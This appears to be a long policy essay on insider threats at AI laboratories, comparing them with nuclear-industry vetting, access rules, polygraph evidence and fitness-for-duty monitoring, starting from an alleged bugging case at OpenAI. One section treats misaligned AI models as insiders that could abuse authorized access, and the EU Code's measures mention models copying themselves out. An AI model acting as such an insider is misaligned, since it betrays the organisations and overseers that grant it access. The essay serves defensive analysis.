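Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port, behind a television in an executive conference room. Investigators believe that Alfozan put it there on 28 September. According to the complaint, as summarized in Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026), security cameras had filmed him near the room many times, although he was not authorized to enter it or join its meetings. Someone had also used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card.

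On 9 October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of planting a recording device in the office. According to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, he, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Prosecutors said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. His lawyers answered that his wife could not legally stay in the US beyond 12 October, and that he was about to start parental leave and was close to becoming a US citizen.

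Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that the government had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

Prosecutors have since become more cautious in their claims. In October they called him a danger to national security, and Judge Alex Tse refused bail. In November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, and Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*).

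At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of the defendant's devices, including dozens from meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have such material for work, so its presence alone does not prove theft. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

OpenAI has found no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. If the allegations are true, the target was executives' conversations in the room, where they discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Rules about who may open which files do not protect spoken conversations.

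The complaint also says Alfozan asked an internal software tool about building addresses, meeting rooms and where leaders met. Smirnov learned Luch's weaknesses by working there for years, but a new employee with a company-wide search tool can collect that kind of knowledge in an afternoon, though the tool Alfozan used kept a record of the questions.

### Who could read OpenAI's code

The way a laboratory stores its code largely determines how many people could copy its methods. In November 2026 NDTV published an account in which five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that it kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace messaging service.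 Some employees had complained to OpenAI's leaders about security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models, or the weights. One of the five sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work.

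These accounts are partly compatible. A company can secure its model weights and still let many programmers read code that reveals how it builds them. How much a thief could have learned from the shared code remains in dispute, and outsiders have no way to judge. The sources are anonymous, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in reassuring people.

The repository's size and disorder may once have protected it, since a thief would have needed time to find anything useful. According to the same report, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can now search that much material. Under the IAEA's scheme, this adds to an insider's knowledge without changing their access. A laboratory that relied on disorder for protection would have to limit who can read what instead.

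Wide access also increases the harm an outsider can do with a stolen account. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including the shared repository.

In August, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one source. It had not done so sooner partly because AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their work openly, and the companies have used a fairly open culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A nuclear operator also loses money when security slows the work, but its product doesn't depend on hundreds of people reading each other's notes.

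### RAND's levels and the European code

The best-known security scale for AI laboratories comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. Each of the scale's five levels describes the kind of attacker a laboratory's defences would probably stop.

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who look for easy opportunities.
3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
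4. Standard operations by leading cyber powers.
5. Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers.

RAND ranked attackers chiefly by their skill, money and time. The IAEA starts from a person's access, authority and knowledge, which distinguish an employee who can't reach the weights from an engineer who administers the servers, though both are insiders. A foreign intelligence service may also recruit the engineer, and it would then have both the resources of a level-five attacker on RAND's scale and a valid login. A company that claims to have reached RAND's security level three has therefore not shown that it could stop every insider.

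RAND's security levels were advice on protecting model weights. The European Union went further with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the Code, including its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models.

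Signatories must set a security goal that specifies the attackers they mean to stop, which must include insiders. An appendix lists the security measures.

- Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control such access.
- Training for staff in how to recognize and report insider threats.
- Limits on the number of people who can reach weights through less protected channels.
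- Checks of training data for signs of tampering.
- Isolated environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out.
- Integrity tests of personnel, to find out whether the insider measures work.

The Code lets a company replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The approach resembles the IAEA's. The Code's phrase "might reasonably obtain" covers people before they have access, much as "could" does in the nuclear definition. The Code also covers sabotage through its checks on training data.

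The background checks, however, depend on access to weights, so a researcher who can read the whole codebase but cannot access the weights may not be checked. Ding took documents about hardware and software, xAI's complaint against OpenAI centred on a presentation, and the recorder at OpenAI was meant to capture speech. Three cases are too few to conclude that weights are safe, especially as a thief can copy them and leave nothing missing. But they suggest that a company could follow the European measures for weights closely and still be exposed to the kinds of loss that have come to light.

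### What the companies promise

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which insiders it did not expect to stop. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards for its models, the company promised to address basic insider risk at the security level it was about to apply to its strongest model. It excluded state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as people with lasting access to systems that process model weights or the right to request temporary access.

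That definition described the staff whose jobs brought them closest to the weights, and had little to do with cunning. The IAEA recommends its strictest measures for the same people. By excluding them, Anthropic acknowledged how hard they are to stop, but left the most serious case unsolved. Anthropic replaced this version of the policy with a rewritten one in February 2026, so the exclusion reflects its position in 2025, not its present commitments.

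Google DeepMind tied its security recommendations to RAND's levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended roughly level two for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Since RAND placed insiders at level three, a laboratory that aimed only for level two would not be promising to stop them, although some level-two measures would still hinder them.

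In its November 2026 reply, OpenAI said that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, but it did not say which insiders it expects to stop or how anyone outside the company could check. Its security team has experience of insider risk, and the company trains its staff. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and turns out to be a spy. Other sessions warn of bribes, seduction and eavesdroppers in cafes. The training should help loyal employees avoid becoming unwitting insiders, but employees who have already decided to steal will mainly learn from it what the company looks for.

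### AI systems as insiders

Some researchers want laboratories and governments to count AI systems themselves as insiders. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, describe a human insider as a person who abuses an organization's trust in a way that could harm it, and argue that the description also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, point out that AI models now have authorized access to classified US networks, while most official definitions of an insider refer only to people. They recommend hostile testing before a model gets access, constant monitoring afterwards, and controls that limit the damage if both fail. They also call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. That claim is too strong, since much of their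 evidence comes from experiments and they concede that a model may not behave the same way in ordinary use. Their practical advice does not depend on it, because a program that can read secret files and send messages needs limits whether or not it resembles a disloyal employee. The IAEA's definition fits such a program badly because it refers to individuals and to intentional acts, and it is unclear what intention means for a model. Martin and Mercer suggest that it might lie in the design, in the instructions, or in behavior that nobody planned. Money and revenge are doubtful motives for software. Identifying a model also does not neutralize it as it does a human thief, because many copies may be running at once, and removing one leaves the others with the same weights and access.

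## Vetting staff before and after they gain access

The IAEA advises nuclear operators to guard against insider threats by vetting people who apply for work that requires access to a facility, and by reassessing them for as long as they have that access. An AI company could copy most of this procedure, but the benefit would depend on whether any check can identify the rare employee who will steal, and on which records the law lets a private company see.

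### Identity, documents and trustworthiness

The IAEA distinguishes three checks in vetting staff. Identity verification confirms that applicants are who they claim to be. Document verification confirms their work history, education and skills, for instance through calls to former employers, universities and referees. A trustworthiness assessment examines their integrity, honesty and reliability.

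Identity and documents are matters of fact. A university either awarded the degree or it didn't, and an operator who gets a wrong answer can usually correct it with another phone call. A trustworthiness assessment is a judgment about how someone will behave, which nobody can look up. The IAEA asks assessors to consider whether the person obeys the law and follows site rules, and to look for circumstances that could supply a motive or expose the person to blackmail:

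- money trouble, such as debts or a wage cut;
- an ideology of concern;
- a desire for revenge, for example over a perceived injustice;
- dependence on drugs, alcohol or sex;
- psychological or psychiatric conditions;
- severe dissatisfaction with work or private life.

Assessors may find these in criminal, financial and medical records, past employment, references, job performance reports and social media. Colleagues can also describe behavior they have seen.

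Most items on the list are common. Any large employer has staff who are in debt or unhappy at work. Smirnov, who stole uranium from the Luch institute, had money trouble, as did most people in Russia in 1992. The IAEA does not rank the motives or suggest how many should disqualify someone.

The IAEA acknowledges that national law may limit all three checks. It leaves each State to decide which jobs need a trustworthiness assessment and how to carry one out, using a graded approach and taking account of its privacy rules. For example, where the law bars employers from seeing medical records, an operator has to assess staff without them.

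An assessment also goes out of date, because people run into debt, fall out with their managers or change their beliefs. The IAEA therefore recommends periodic reassessment, with more frequent and thorough checks for people who have more access and authority. If someone's circumstances change, the employer can reduce their access or remove them from a management post until it has reassessed them. This gives the employer an option between ignoring the problem and dismissing the person. Staff may also be more honest about a problem such as a gambling debt if they expect to lose a few weeks' access rather than their job.

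### How an American power reactor grants access

Nuclear power companies in the United States do their own vetting under a federal rule, 10 CFR 73.56. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission first published the rule in May 1991, according to its *Access Authorization*. Later security orders brought more thorough background investigations (Federal Register, 2009). The current requirements are online in the eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*.

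The rule applies to anyone who will have unescorted access to the plant's protected area or the vital areas inside it. It also applies to people who could affect safety or security through a computer, including remotely, and to the officials who decide who gets access. The company must complete the following steps.

1. **Consent.** The applicant signs a consent form and discloses their personal history. Refusing or lying is enough reason to deny access. The applicant can see the information the company collects and correct mistakes.
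2. **Identity.** The company confirms the applicant's Social Security number and, for foreign nationals, their immigration status.
3. **Employment.** The company looks at the past three years. It contacts every employer from the latest year and, for each month of the two years before that, the main one. If a former employer does not answer within three business days, the company looks for another source.
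4. **Credit.** The company reviews the full credit history, including signs of fraud. If someone has lived abroad and has less than seven years of credit history in the United States, the company must document its attempts to get information from the other country.
5. **Reputation.** The company questions referees, who can't be close relatives or members of the applicant's household.
6. **Criminal record.** An official at the company reviews the applicant's entire criminal history. A companion rule, which FindLaw reproduces, bases this check on fingerprints.
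7. **Psychology.** The applicant takes a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist then interviews anyone whose scores cross a preset threshold, and everyone who is applying for one of the most critical jobs.

The company's reviewing official then decides whether the person is trustworthy and reliable. The official must have all the information before granting access but can deny it as soon as something disqualifying turns up. The information is valid for only 30 days. The rule doesn't assign points or set a pass mark, so two officials could reach different decisions about the same applicant.

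An applicant whom the company turns down has a right to know why, to submit more information and to have an impartial manager review the decision. They have no access during the review. Reactor operators share information about refusals, and another plant can't let the person in, even with an escort, until it has completed the full initial process itself. This stops a rejected applicant from simply trying the next plant. It also means that a mistaken refusal does more harm to the applicant, whose appeal goes to the same company that turned them down.

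Companies must repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For people in key posts, including security managers, reactor operators, network administrators and those who grant access, these checks are due at least every three years and a new psychological assessment at least every five. If a check is overdue, the company must withdraw the person's access until it is complete. Supervisors also review each person every year, and staff must promptly report their own arrests and criminal charges. The reviewing official must reconsider the person's access on the day the report arrives.

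Even with checks every three years, an insider could start and finish a theft between two of them. Smirnov completed his thefts within a year, and Ding's uploads from Google lasted just under a year. Between checks, the rule relies on supervisors and coworkers to notice changes. That safeguard apparently failed with Sharif Mobley, whose colleagues did not report his talk of holy war.

The program may soon change, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) includes proposals on access authorization.

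### The Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons sites, has a stricter system for its most dangerous jobs. It created the system by merging two older ones, as its *Human Reliability Program* (2004) explains. The current rules, in the eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* (10 CFR 712), cover people who have access to Category I material, work with or guard nuclear explosives, or know the weak points in the protection of shipments.

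Managers can nominate other posts for vetting if the holder could seriously harm national security. They must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the nomination unnecessary, and introduce those controls if practicable.

A candidate needs a "Q" access authorization, the department's highest clearance, and must pass four reviews, which the department repeats every year.

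- A supervisor reports on the person's reliability from personal knowledge.
- Medical staff assess the person's health. A psychologist conducts an interview every year and gives a written test every third year.
- A manager considers those results together with random drug and alcohol tests.
- A security specialist goes through the person's security file.

People in some posts must also pass a counterintelligence evaluation, which may involve a polygraph. The evaluation is no longer a general requirement, according to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*. A clearance does not guarantee a place in the program, because officials may refuse certification over a concern they already resolved in the person's favor when granting the clearance.

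A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately take them off these duties and keep them out of the areas that hold Category I material, even with an escort. Written notice follows within five business days. Under the rules, removal is a precaution rather than a finding against the person, and it is not in itself a reason to cut their pay. Officials can then reinstate the employee, ask for treatment or further assessment, or revoke the certification. Paid removal is a practical version of the temporary reduction in access that the IAEA suggests, and it makes it much easier for a supervisor to act on a doubt.

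An employee who loses certification has 20 working days to request reconsideration or a hearing before an administrative judge. A lawyer may attend at the employee's expense. The employee must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification, and the judge does not consider evidence of reform since the decision. The judge must resolve any doubt against the employee.

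This appeal is more independent than the one at a power reactor, but the employee starts at a disadvantage. That disadvantage may be justified for someone who handles nuclear explosives, but it would be hard to defend for several thousand programmers, most of whom could do far less damage.

The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published in May, would cause the regulation to expire on 13 July 2031 unless the department extended it.

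### Vetting by the State in Britain

The United Kingdom gives the State a larger part in vetting. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, the regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation, must approve people in posts specified in a site's security plan. At the lowest level, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, an employer checks identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions. At the higher levels, government officials also search records held by the Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency. Employers can't see these records.

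British officials normally expect an applicant to have lived in the country for about five years for a Security Check, and ten for Developed Vetting, the most intrusive level. They can't assess someone if they can obtain few records about that person's life. A residence requirement excludes some of the same people as a nationality rule, but they can eventually meet it without changing their citizenship.

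### How many people a screen would flag

Both American programs aim to identify people who may do harm. Such people are rare, so even a good screen will flag mostly honest employees. Suppose an AI company has 3,000 staff, three of whom would steal its secrets given the chance. Its screen catches 80 percent of would-be thieves and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. These figures are invented, and the screen is probably better than any real one.

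- Would-be thieves flagged: 3 × 0.80 = 2.4
- Honest staff flagged: 2,997 × 0.10 ≈ 300
- Total flagged: about 302
- Share of flagged staff who are would-be thieves: 2.4 ÷ 302 ≈ 0.8 percent

The screen therefore flags about 302 people, of whom two or three, or roughly 1 in 126, are would-be thieves. For half of those flagged to be would-be thieves, the screen could wrongly flag only about one honest employee in 1,250.

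The screen still reduces the risk. Before it, one employee in 1,000 was a would-be thief. Among the 2,698 who pass, the figure is about one in 4,500. But one person can commit a disastrous theft, and if the screen's errors are independent, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one of the three would-be thieves passes.

What the company does with the 302 people flagged matters more than the percentages. If it dismisses them all, it loses a tenth of its staff to remove two or three real cases. Investigating them would do less damage, though 302 careful investigations would take a long time. A second screen with the same error rates would cut the group to about 32, including two real cases, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first screen's. Two checks that both draw on credit records, for example, will tend to flag the same indebted people.

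Screening fewer people also helps. If only 100 employees can copy the model weights, the same screen wrongly flags about ten of them. A flagged person is no more likely to be guilty, but a company can interview ten people properly and hear their explanations.

### Evidence from the polygraph

The best evidence on screening concerns the polygraph, a machine that records bodily responses such as breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is a detailed review of the research by a panel of American scientists. The National Academies' account of the review, also titled *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002), describes a calculation much like the one above. A hypothetical agency tests 10,000 employees, including ten spies who don't try to beat the test.

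If the examiners set the test to catch 80 percent of spies, it catches eight of the ten, but about 1,600 loyal employees also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 loyal employees fail, it catches two spies. The panel's chairman, the statistician Stephen Fienberg, told IT World Canada that too low a threshold labels many truthful people as deceptive, while too high a threshold lets too many liars through.

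Across 52 sets of laboratory results, the National Research Council found that the polygraph separated lies from truth better than chance. However, the people in those experiments had little at stake and no training in how to beat the test. Mental tricks as simple as counting backward may alter the readings. Polygraph examiners argue that the test works better on people with more at stake, but the National Research Council found no convincing theory or data to support this claim.

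Most of the evidence on polygraphs comes from tests that ask about a particular event, such as a mock theft. An employer screening staff has no such event to ask about, so the questions are vague. If an examiner asks whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, an honest employee may worry about a careless remark from years ago and react as a liar would. *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) reports that a National Academies panel advised the government not to rely on the polygraph to screen employees.

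Congress told the Department of Energy to revise its polygraph program in light of the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) later set out the remaining options, from expanding polygraph screening to ending it. In 2019, the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar examined newer polygraph research and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the panel's findings still stood.

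There appears to be no comparable body of research testing whether criminal, credit and employment checks predict insider theft. Such tests would be difficult to run because employers rarely learn what became of the applicants they rejected, and too few insiders are caught to compare with other employees who passed the checks. Employers therefore do not currently know whether a criminal record is a better or worse guide than a polygraph chart.

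### What vetting does besides predict

Defenders of vetting can reply that it was never meant to identify thieves by itself. Some people with a false identity or a serious conviction will not apply if they expect a check. Nobody knows how many, but checks cost fairly little to run. Vetting may also deter honest applicants, particularly those who would prefer to keep their medical histories private.

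Vetting also makes later measures work better. A log that traces a download to an employee is useful only if the company knows who that employee really is. A first assessment gives supervisors a baseline for noticing later changes, such as a sudden change in someone's debts. A signed declaration gives the company specific claims to check, so it doesn't have to judge the employee's character or loyalty. For example, comparing a yearly declaration of outside work with public company records might have exposed the start-up roles that prosecutors said Ding hid from Google.

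The false alarms calculated above are least of a problem for checks on facts, because an employer can resolve them by looking at another document. Such checks might have exposed the Koeberg saboteur's desertion from the army, but not Smirnov's later decision to steal.

### What an AI company may check

Federal rules require reactor operators to vet their staff, while AI companies usually do so voluntarily and under tighter legal limits. The table covers the rules for private employers in the United States, including some from California, where several of the largest AI companies are based.

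| Subject | What the company can usually do itself | Where it would need the State |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and immigration status | Inspect each new employee's documents | To confirm them against official databases |
| Work history | Question former employers and referees | To oblige rivals to share refusals of access, as reactor operators do |
| Criminal record | Search court records, in California only after a conditional job offer | To search FBI files by fingerprint |
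| Credit history | Buy a report with written permission; California allows this only for certain jobs, including some with access to trade secrets | To obtain reliable records from some foreign countries |
| Health and psychology | Require an examination after a job offer, if everyone entering that type of job takes one | To make psychological testing a legal duty, as at reactors |
| Links to foreign intelligence | Ask the applicant and read public posts | To search intelligence files |

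Three federal laws set most of these limits. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must get a person's written permission before buying a background report on them, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations, which include psychological tests designed to reveal a disorder. Once someone has started work, the employer generally needs a job-related reason to require such an examination. A company that copied the Human Reliability Program's yearly psychological interviews for all its researchers would probably break this law.

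The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs, with exceptions for security firms and a few others. Given the evidence, AI companies lose little from this restriction.

European law is stricter about criminal records. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an employer may process them only under official control or where national law authorizes it. A company with offices in several countries may therefore be unable to vet all its staff to the same standard, even if they have access to the same files.

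AI companies also have no equivalent of the reactor operators' shared record of people refused access. One would be useful because, as Mint reports, employees in the industry often move between rivals. But because there are only a handful of leading laboratories, a wrong entry could end a researcher's career. The record would need a legal basis and a way to appeal to someone outside the companies.

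### Foreign researchers and security clearances

The hardest dispute is over nationality. Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China by some measures. That figure is based on where people took their first degree, so it does not show how many are Chinese citizens or how many work in the United States. Still, a laboratory that excluded foreign researchers would lose much of its talent.

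Officials in the Trump administration have called the employment of Chinese nationals by AI companies a security vulnerability and alleged that some share secrets with Beijing. Serious arguments support their view. A foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives at home, whatever the employee's own views. American investigators may be unable to check a person's record in a country that won't cooperate. Khan took URENCO's centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, with consequences that lasted for decades.

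Nationality, however, is a very crude screen. Suppose that half of the 3,000 employees in the earlier example are foreign and, to make the best case for a ban, that they include all three would-be thieves. A ban would remove the three thieves and 1,497 honest people, or one thief for every 500 employees removed. The imaginary screen did about four times better, even with its false alarms. In reality, some of the thieves would probably be citizens, as Smirnov was at Luch and Robert Hanssen was at the FBI.

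A ban could also help the country it targets. Researchers who can't work in the United States may take their skills to a competitor, and those who stay may be less willing to report a colleague to an employer that distrusts them.

A company in the United States needs a government rule or contract to justify reserving posts for citizens. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act generally stops employers from preferring citizens to most permanent residents and refugees. Both have exceptions where the government imposes a security requirement. Export rules can also require a company to get a licence before it shows certain technology to a foreign national. Reserving a post for citizens may exclude someone only temporarily, because permanent residents can become citizens. Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of bugging an OpenAI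 conference room, was a permanent resident and, according to his lawyers, close to becoming a citizen.

Security clearances would judge people individually, which is fairer than a nationality ban. Government investigators can search files that a company can't, and may interview an applicant's friends and relatives. But AI Frontiers reports that a standard government check can take months or years, and might be impossible for many of the people a laboratory would want to hire. Clearances in the United States are normally for citizens only, so in practice requiring them would exclude many of the same people as a nationality ban. A company also needs a government sponsor to obtain clearances for its staff.

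A clearance does not prove loyalty either. Edward Snowden had one when he copied secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA), which monitors foreign communications. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the leak, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". It responded by increasing monitoring and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions.

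### Which posts to vet most strictly

The number of people who would need a clearance is disputed. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work does not require direct access to the weights of the most advanced model, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, warned that top engineers would leave for start-ups if they had to live in rural North Dakota. He was objecting to isolation, which is a heavier burden than a background check. Under Nevo's approach, most staff would face neither isolation nor a background check.

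A laboratory that followed the graded approach would therefore start with the people who can copy the weights, the administrators of the computers that hold them, and the staff who grant access or investigate suspicious activity. These roles closely match the key posts at a power reactor. Government help would be most valuable for this group, which is small enough that the company could review each person annually, give them a fair hearing if a concern arises, and remove them from the role with pay while it looks into the concern.

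Programmers who can read most of the code need a lighter assessment: verification of their identity and work history, a criminal record check where the law allows it, and a regular declaration of outside jobs. The EU's Code of Practice may leave this group unchecked. Cleaners and visiting technicians can have an identity check and an escort in sensitive rooms.

Vetting is one of the few measures that can protect algorithmic secrets people carry in their heads, because it applies to people rather than files. But it is harder to use for these secrets than for model weights. Far more people know valuable methods than can access the weights, so a strict screen would wrongly flag many more of them. Following the Department of Energy's rule about trying other controls first, a laboratory should reduce the number of people who know a complete method before deciding how deeply to investigate those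 who still do.

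## Watching for changes in behavior and fitness

An employee who passes vetting may fall into debt, start drinking or begin copying files long before the next check. Nuclear operators watch for such changes in three ways, each using a different kind of evidence.

- Fitness for duty deals with impairment. The operator wants to know whether drugs, alcohol, fatigue or illness make someone unfit to work.
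- Behavioral observation deals with conduct that supervisors and colleagues can see, such as threats or a sudden interest in other people's work.
- Automated monitoring deals with patterns in data. Software might notice that a badge has opened a storeroom at an unusual hour, for example.

Someone can look harmless on one kind of evidence and suspicious on another. Smirnov, who stole uranium from the Luch institute, was a respected employee and apparently sober, so his managers would have learned nothing from a drug test and his colleagues had little reason to worry. A record of how often he was alone with the uranium might have been more useful.

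### What the IAEA asks of managers

The IAEA advises operators to train managers to recognize worrying behavior and report it to the right person. Operators should consider random drug and alcohol tests during shifts, and may also monitor employees' health periodically. The IAEA suggests offering help to staff with financial, medical or psychological problems. Vetting looks for the same problems but doesn't solve them, whereas a loan to an employee in debt might remove the motive. Smirnov, for example, needed only enough money for a refrigerator and a stove.

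The IAEA's measures against insiders also include good working conditions, rewards and recognition, on the theory that they improve morale and loyalty. Staff should also know that deliberate violations bring penalties, since the prospect of dismissal or prosecution may deter some people.

Everyone on a site should learn what the threats are and what to report. Training should encourage employees to tell security managers if anyone tries to intimidate them. The operator should investigate these reports, because a small breach may be preparation for a larger act. In the case of A. Q. Khan, a colleague's reports led to no official investigation.

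Managers should also make clear that employees can report suspicious behavior without fear of discipline. This is hard to reconcile with penalties for breaking rules when the person reporting has broken one too. Suppose a technician lends a colleague a badge and later suspects the colleague of theft. If the technician would be fired for admitting the loan, the technician has a good reason to keep quiet. The IAEA does not discuss this conflict, but an operator could promise a lighter penalty to anyone who comes forward promptly.

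### How American reactors watch their staff

In the United States, a federal rule called 10 CFR Part 26 requires reactor operators to run a fitness-for-duty program. The program covers people with unescorted access to the plant's protected area, including contractors, and the staff who run its drug and alcohol tests. The operator tests them before granting access, at random afterwards, when they seem impaired, after certain accidents, and as a follow-up to an earlier violation. The rule also limits working hours for people in critical jobs, generally to 16 in any 24 hours and 72 in any week.

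A positive laboratory result goes first to a physician, the medical review officer, who asks the employee whether there is a legitimate explanation such as a prescription. If there is none, an employee with a first violation loses access for at least 14 days, and a substance abuse expert must assess them before they can return. Someone who refuses a test or tries to cheat loses access permanently. Treating deception more severely than drug use makes sense in a program that depends on trust.

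Everyone in the program is observed and must also observe others, reporting colleagues who seem impaired or who use or possess alcohol on site. The access rule described in the previous section, 10 CFR 73.56, adds a duty to report questionable behavior that might point to sabotage. Supervisors and other designated managers pass these reports to the reviewing official, who decides whether the person keeps access. Under these rules, the bottles of alcohol that a guard found on the man who later sabotaged Koeberg would have been reason enough to report him to someone who could withdraw his badge.

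Operators must also have an insider mitigation program, which combines elements of vetting, fitness for duty, computer security and physical protection. It is meant to monitor whether people with access remain trustworthy and to limit what an insider could do to the reactor. Combining these elements allows someone who sees them all to recognize a pattern in events that may each seem unimportant to the person who records them, such as a failed drug test, an argument with a supervisor and an attempt to open the wrong door.

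### What drug tests reveal about intent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has about 35 years of fitness-for-duty results from operators. In its latest assessment, the NRC (2026) found that contractors test positive two to three times as often as operators' own employees, both before access and in random tests. Each year, 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations are attempts to cheat. In most of these attempts, the person submits a sample that isn't from their own body, such as synthetic urine. Operators' own employees rarely do this. The figures include only attempts that testers noticed, so the true share may be higher.

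The tests are also fallible. Operators send laboratories disguised samples whose contents they know, and every year these reveal unsatisfactory work, including failures to detect drugs.

None of this testing measures malicious intent, and a spy who doesn't use drugs would pass every test. A positive result shows that someone has taken a drug. It justifies further questions, because dependence might lead to debts or blackmail, but most drug users have no wish to damage a reactor. An attempt to cheat is more worrying because the employee is deceiving their employer about something that matters, though the obvious motive is to keep a job. Random testing is easier to justify as a safety measure, since an impaired reactor operator can cause an accident without meaning any harm.

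### The American proposal of June 2026

On 26 June 2026 the NRC published a proposal to relax many of its security rules, in response to an executive order from President Trump. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* describes the 253-page document as an "omnibus" overhaul. The table lists the main changes to how operators check and watch their staff.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
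|---|---|---|
| Random tests of most plant employees | Tests each year equal to 50 percent of the workforce | 25 percent |
| Saliva samples | Only where a collector must watch the person give the sample | Allowed for every kind of test |
| Fitness-for-duty refresher training | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| Workers building safety or security equipment | Must be in a fitness-for-duty program | May work under escort instead |
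| Repeat credit checks | Required | Dropped |
| Yearly review by a supervisor | Required for everyone with unescorted access | Only for people whose supervisor sees them too rarely to judge them |
| Repeat criminal checks | At fixed intervals | Less often if the operator joins a government service that reports new arrests |
| Audits of access programs | Every 24 months, or 12 for contractors' programs | Every 36 months, or 24 for contractors' programs |

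The 50 percent rate would still apply to licensed reactor operators, security staff, the people who run the testing program, and supervisors of critical work. For the rest of the operator's own employees, the chance of being tested would fall by less than half. Employees go back into the pool after each test, so some are tested twice in a year and others not at all. If the operator draws names often and independently, the chance of at least one test is 1 − e^(−rt), where r is the yearly rate and t is the number of years. That chance is 39 percent in a year at the current rate and 22 percent at the proposed one. Over three years, it is 78 percent and 53 percent.

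Other changes would make the program stricter. A collector can watch someone give a saliva sample without invading their privacy, which would prevent most of the ways people cheat on urine tests. But saliva generally shows more recent drug use, so it may miss drugs taken several days earlier. An employee who admits taking another person's prescription drug would be treated as having failed the test, even without clinical signs of abuse. Small plants would have to share a testing pool with other sites, because employees in a tiny workforce can guess when they will be tested.

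Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the proposal would also expand remote assessments of fitness. A clinician could examine an employee by video after a suspected violation, but a trained person would have to be in the room with the employee to notice signs such as the smell of alcohol.

The changes make access authorization rely more on behavioral observation. The NRC argues that repeat credit checks add little, because updated criminal records and observant colleagues are better at revealing new concerns. But operators would train those colleagues half as often, and many supervisors would no longer have to write an annual review. Writing one makes a busy manager think about each person separately. Daily contact may give the manager better information but does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

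Some future reactors would have still lighter rules. An operator could drop psychological assessments, and replace full training in behavioral observation with brief advice on what to report, if it could show that an attacker had no way to cause a serious release of radiation, even with no guards or emergency action to prevent it. This is an example of the graded approach, but it considers only sabotage, so it would be a poor model for a site where theft is the main danger.

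The insider mitigation program would also change, because it draws on the rules for access and fitness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the proposal together with a draft revision of its guide to such programs.

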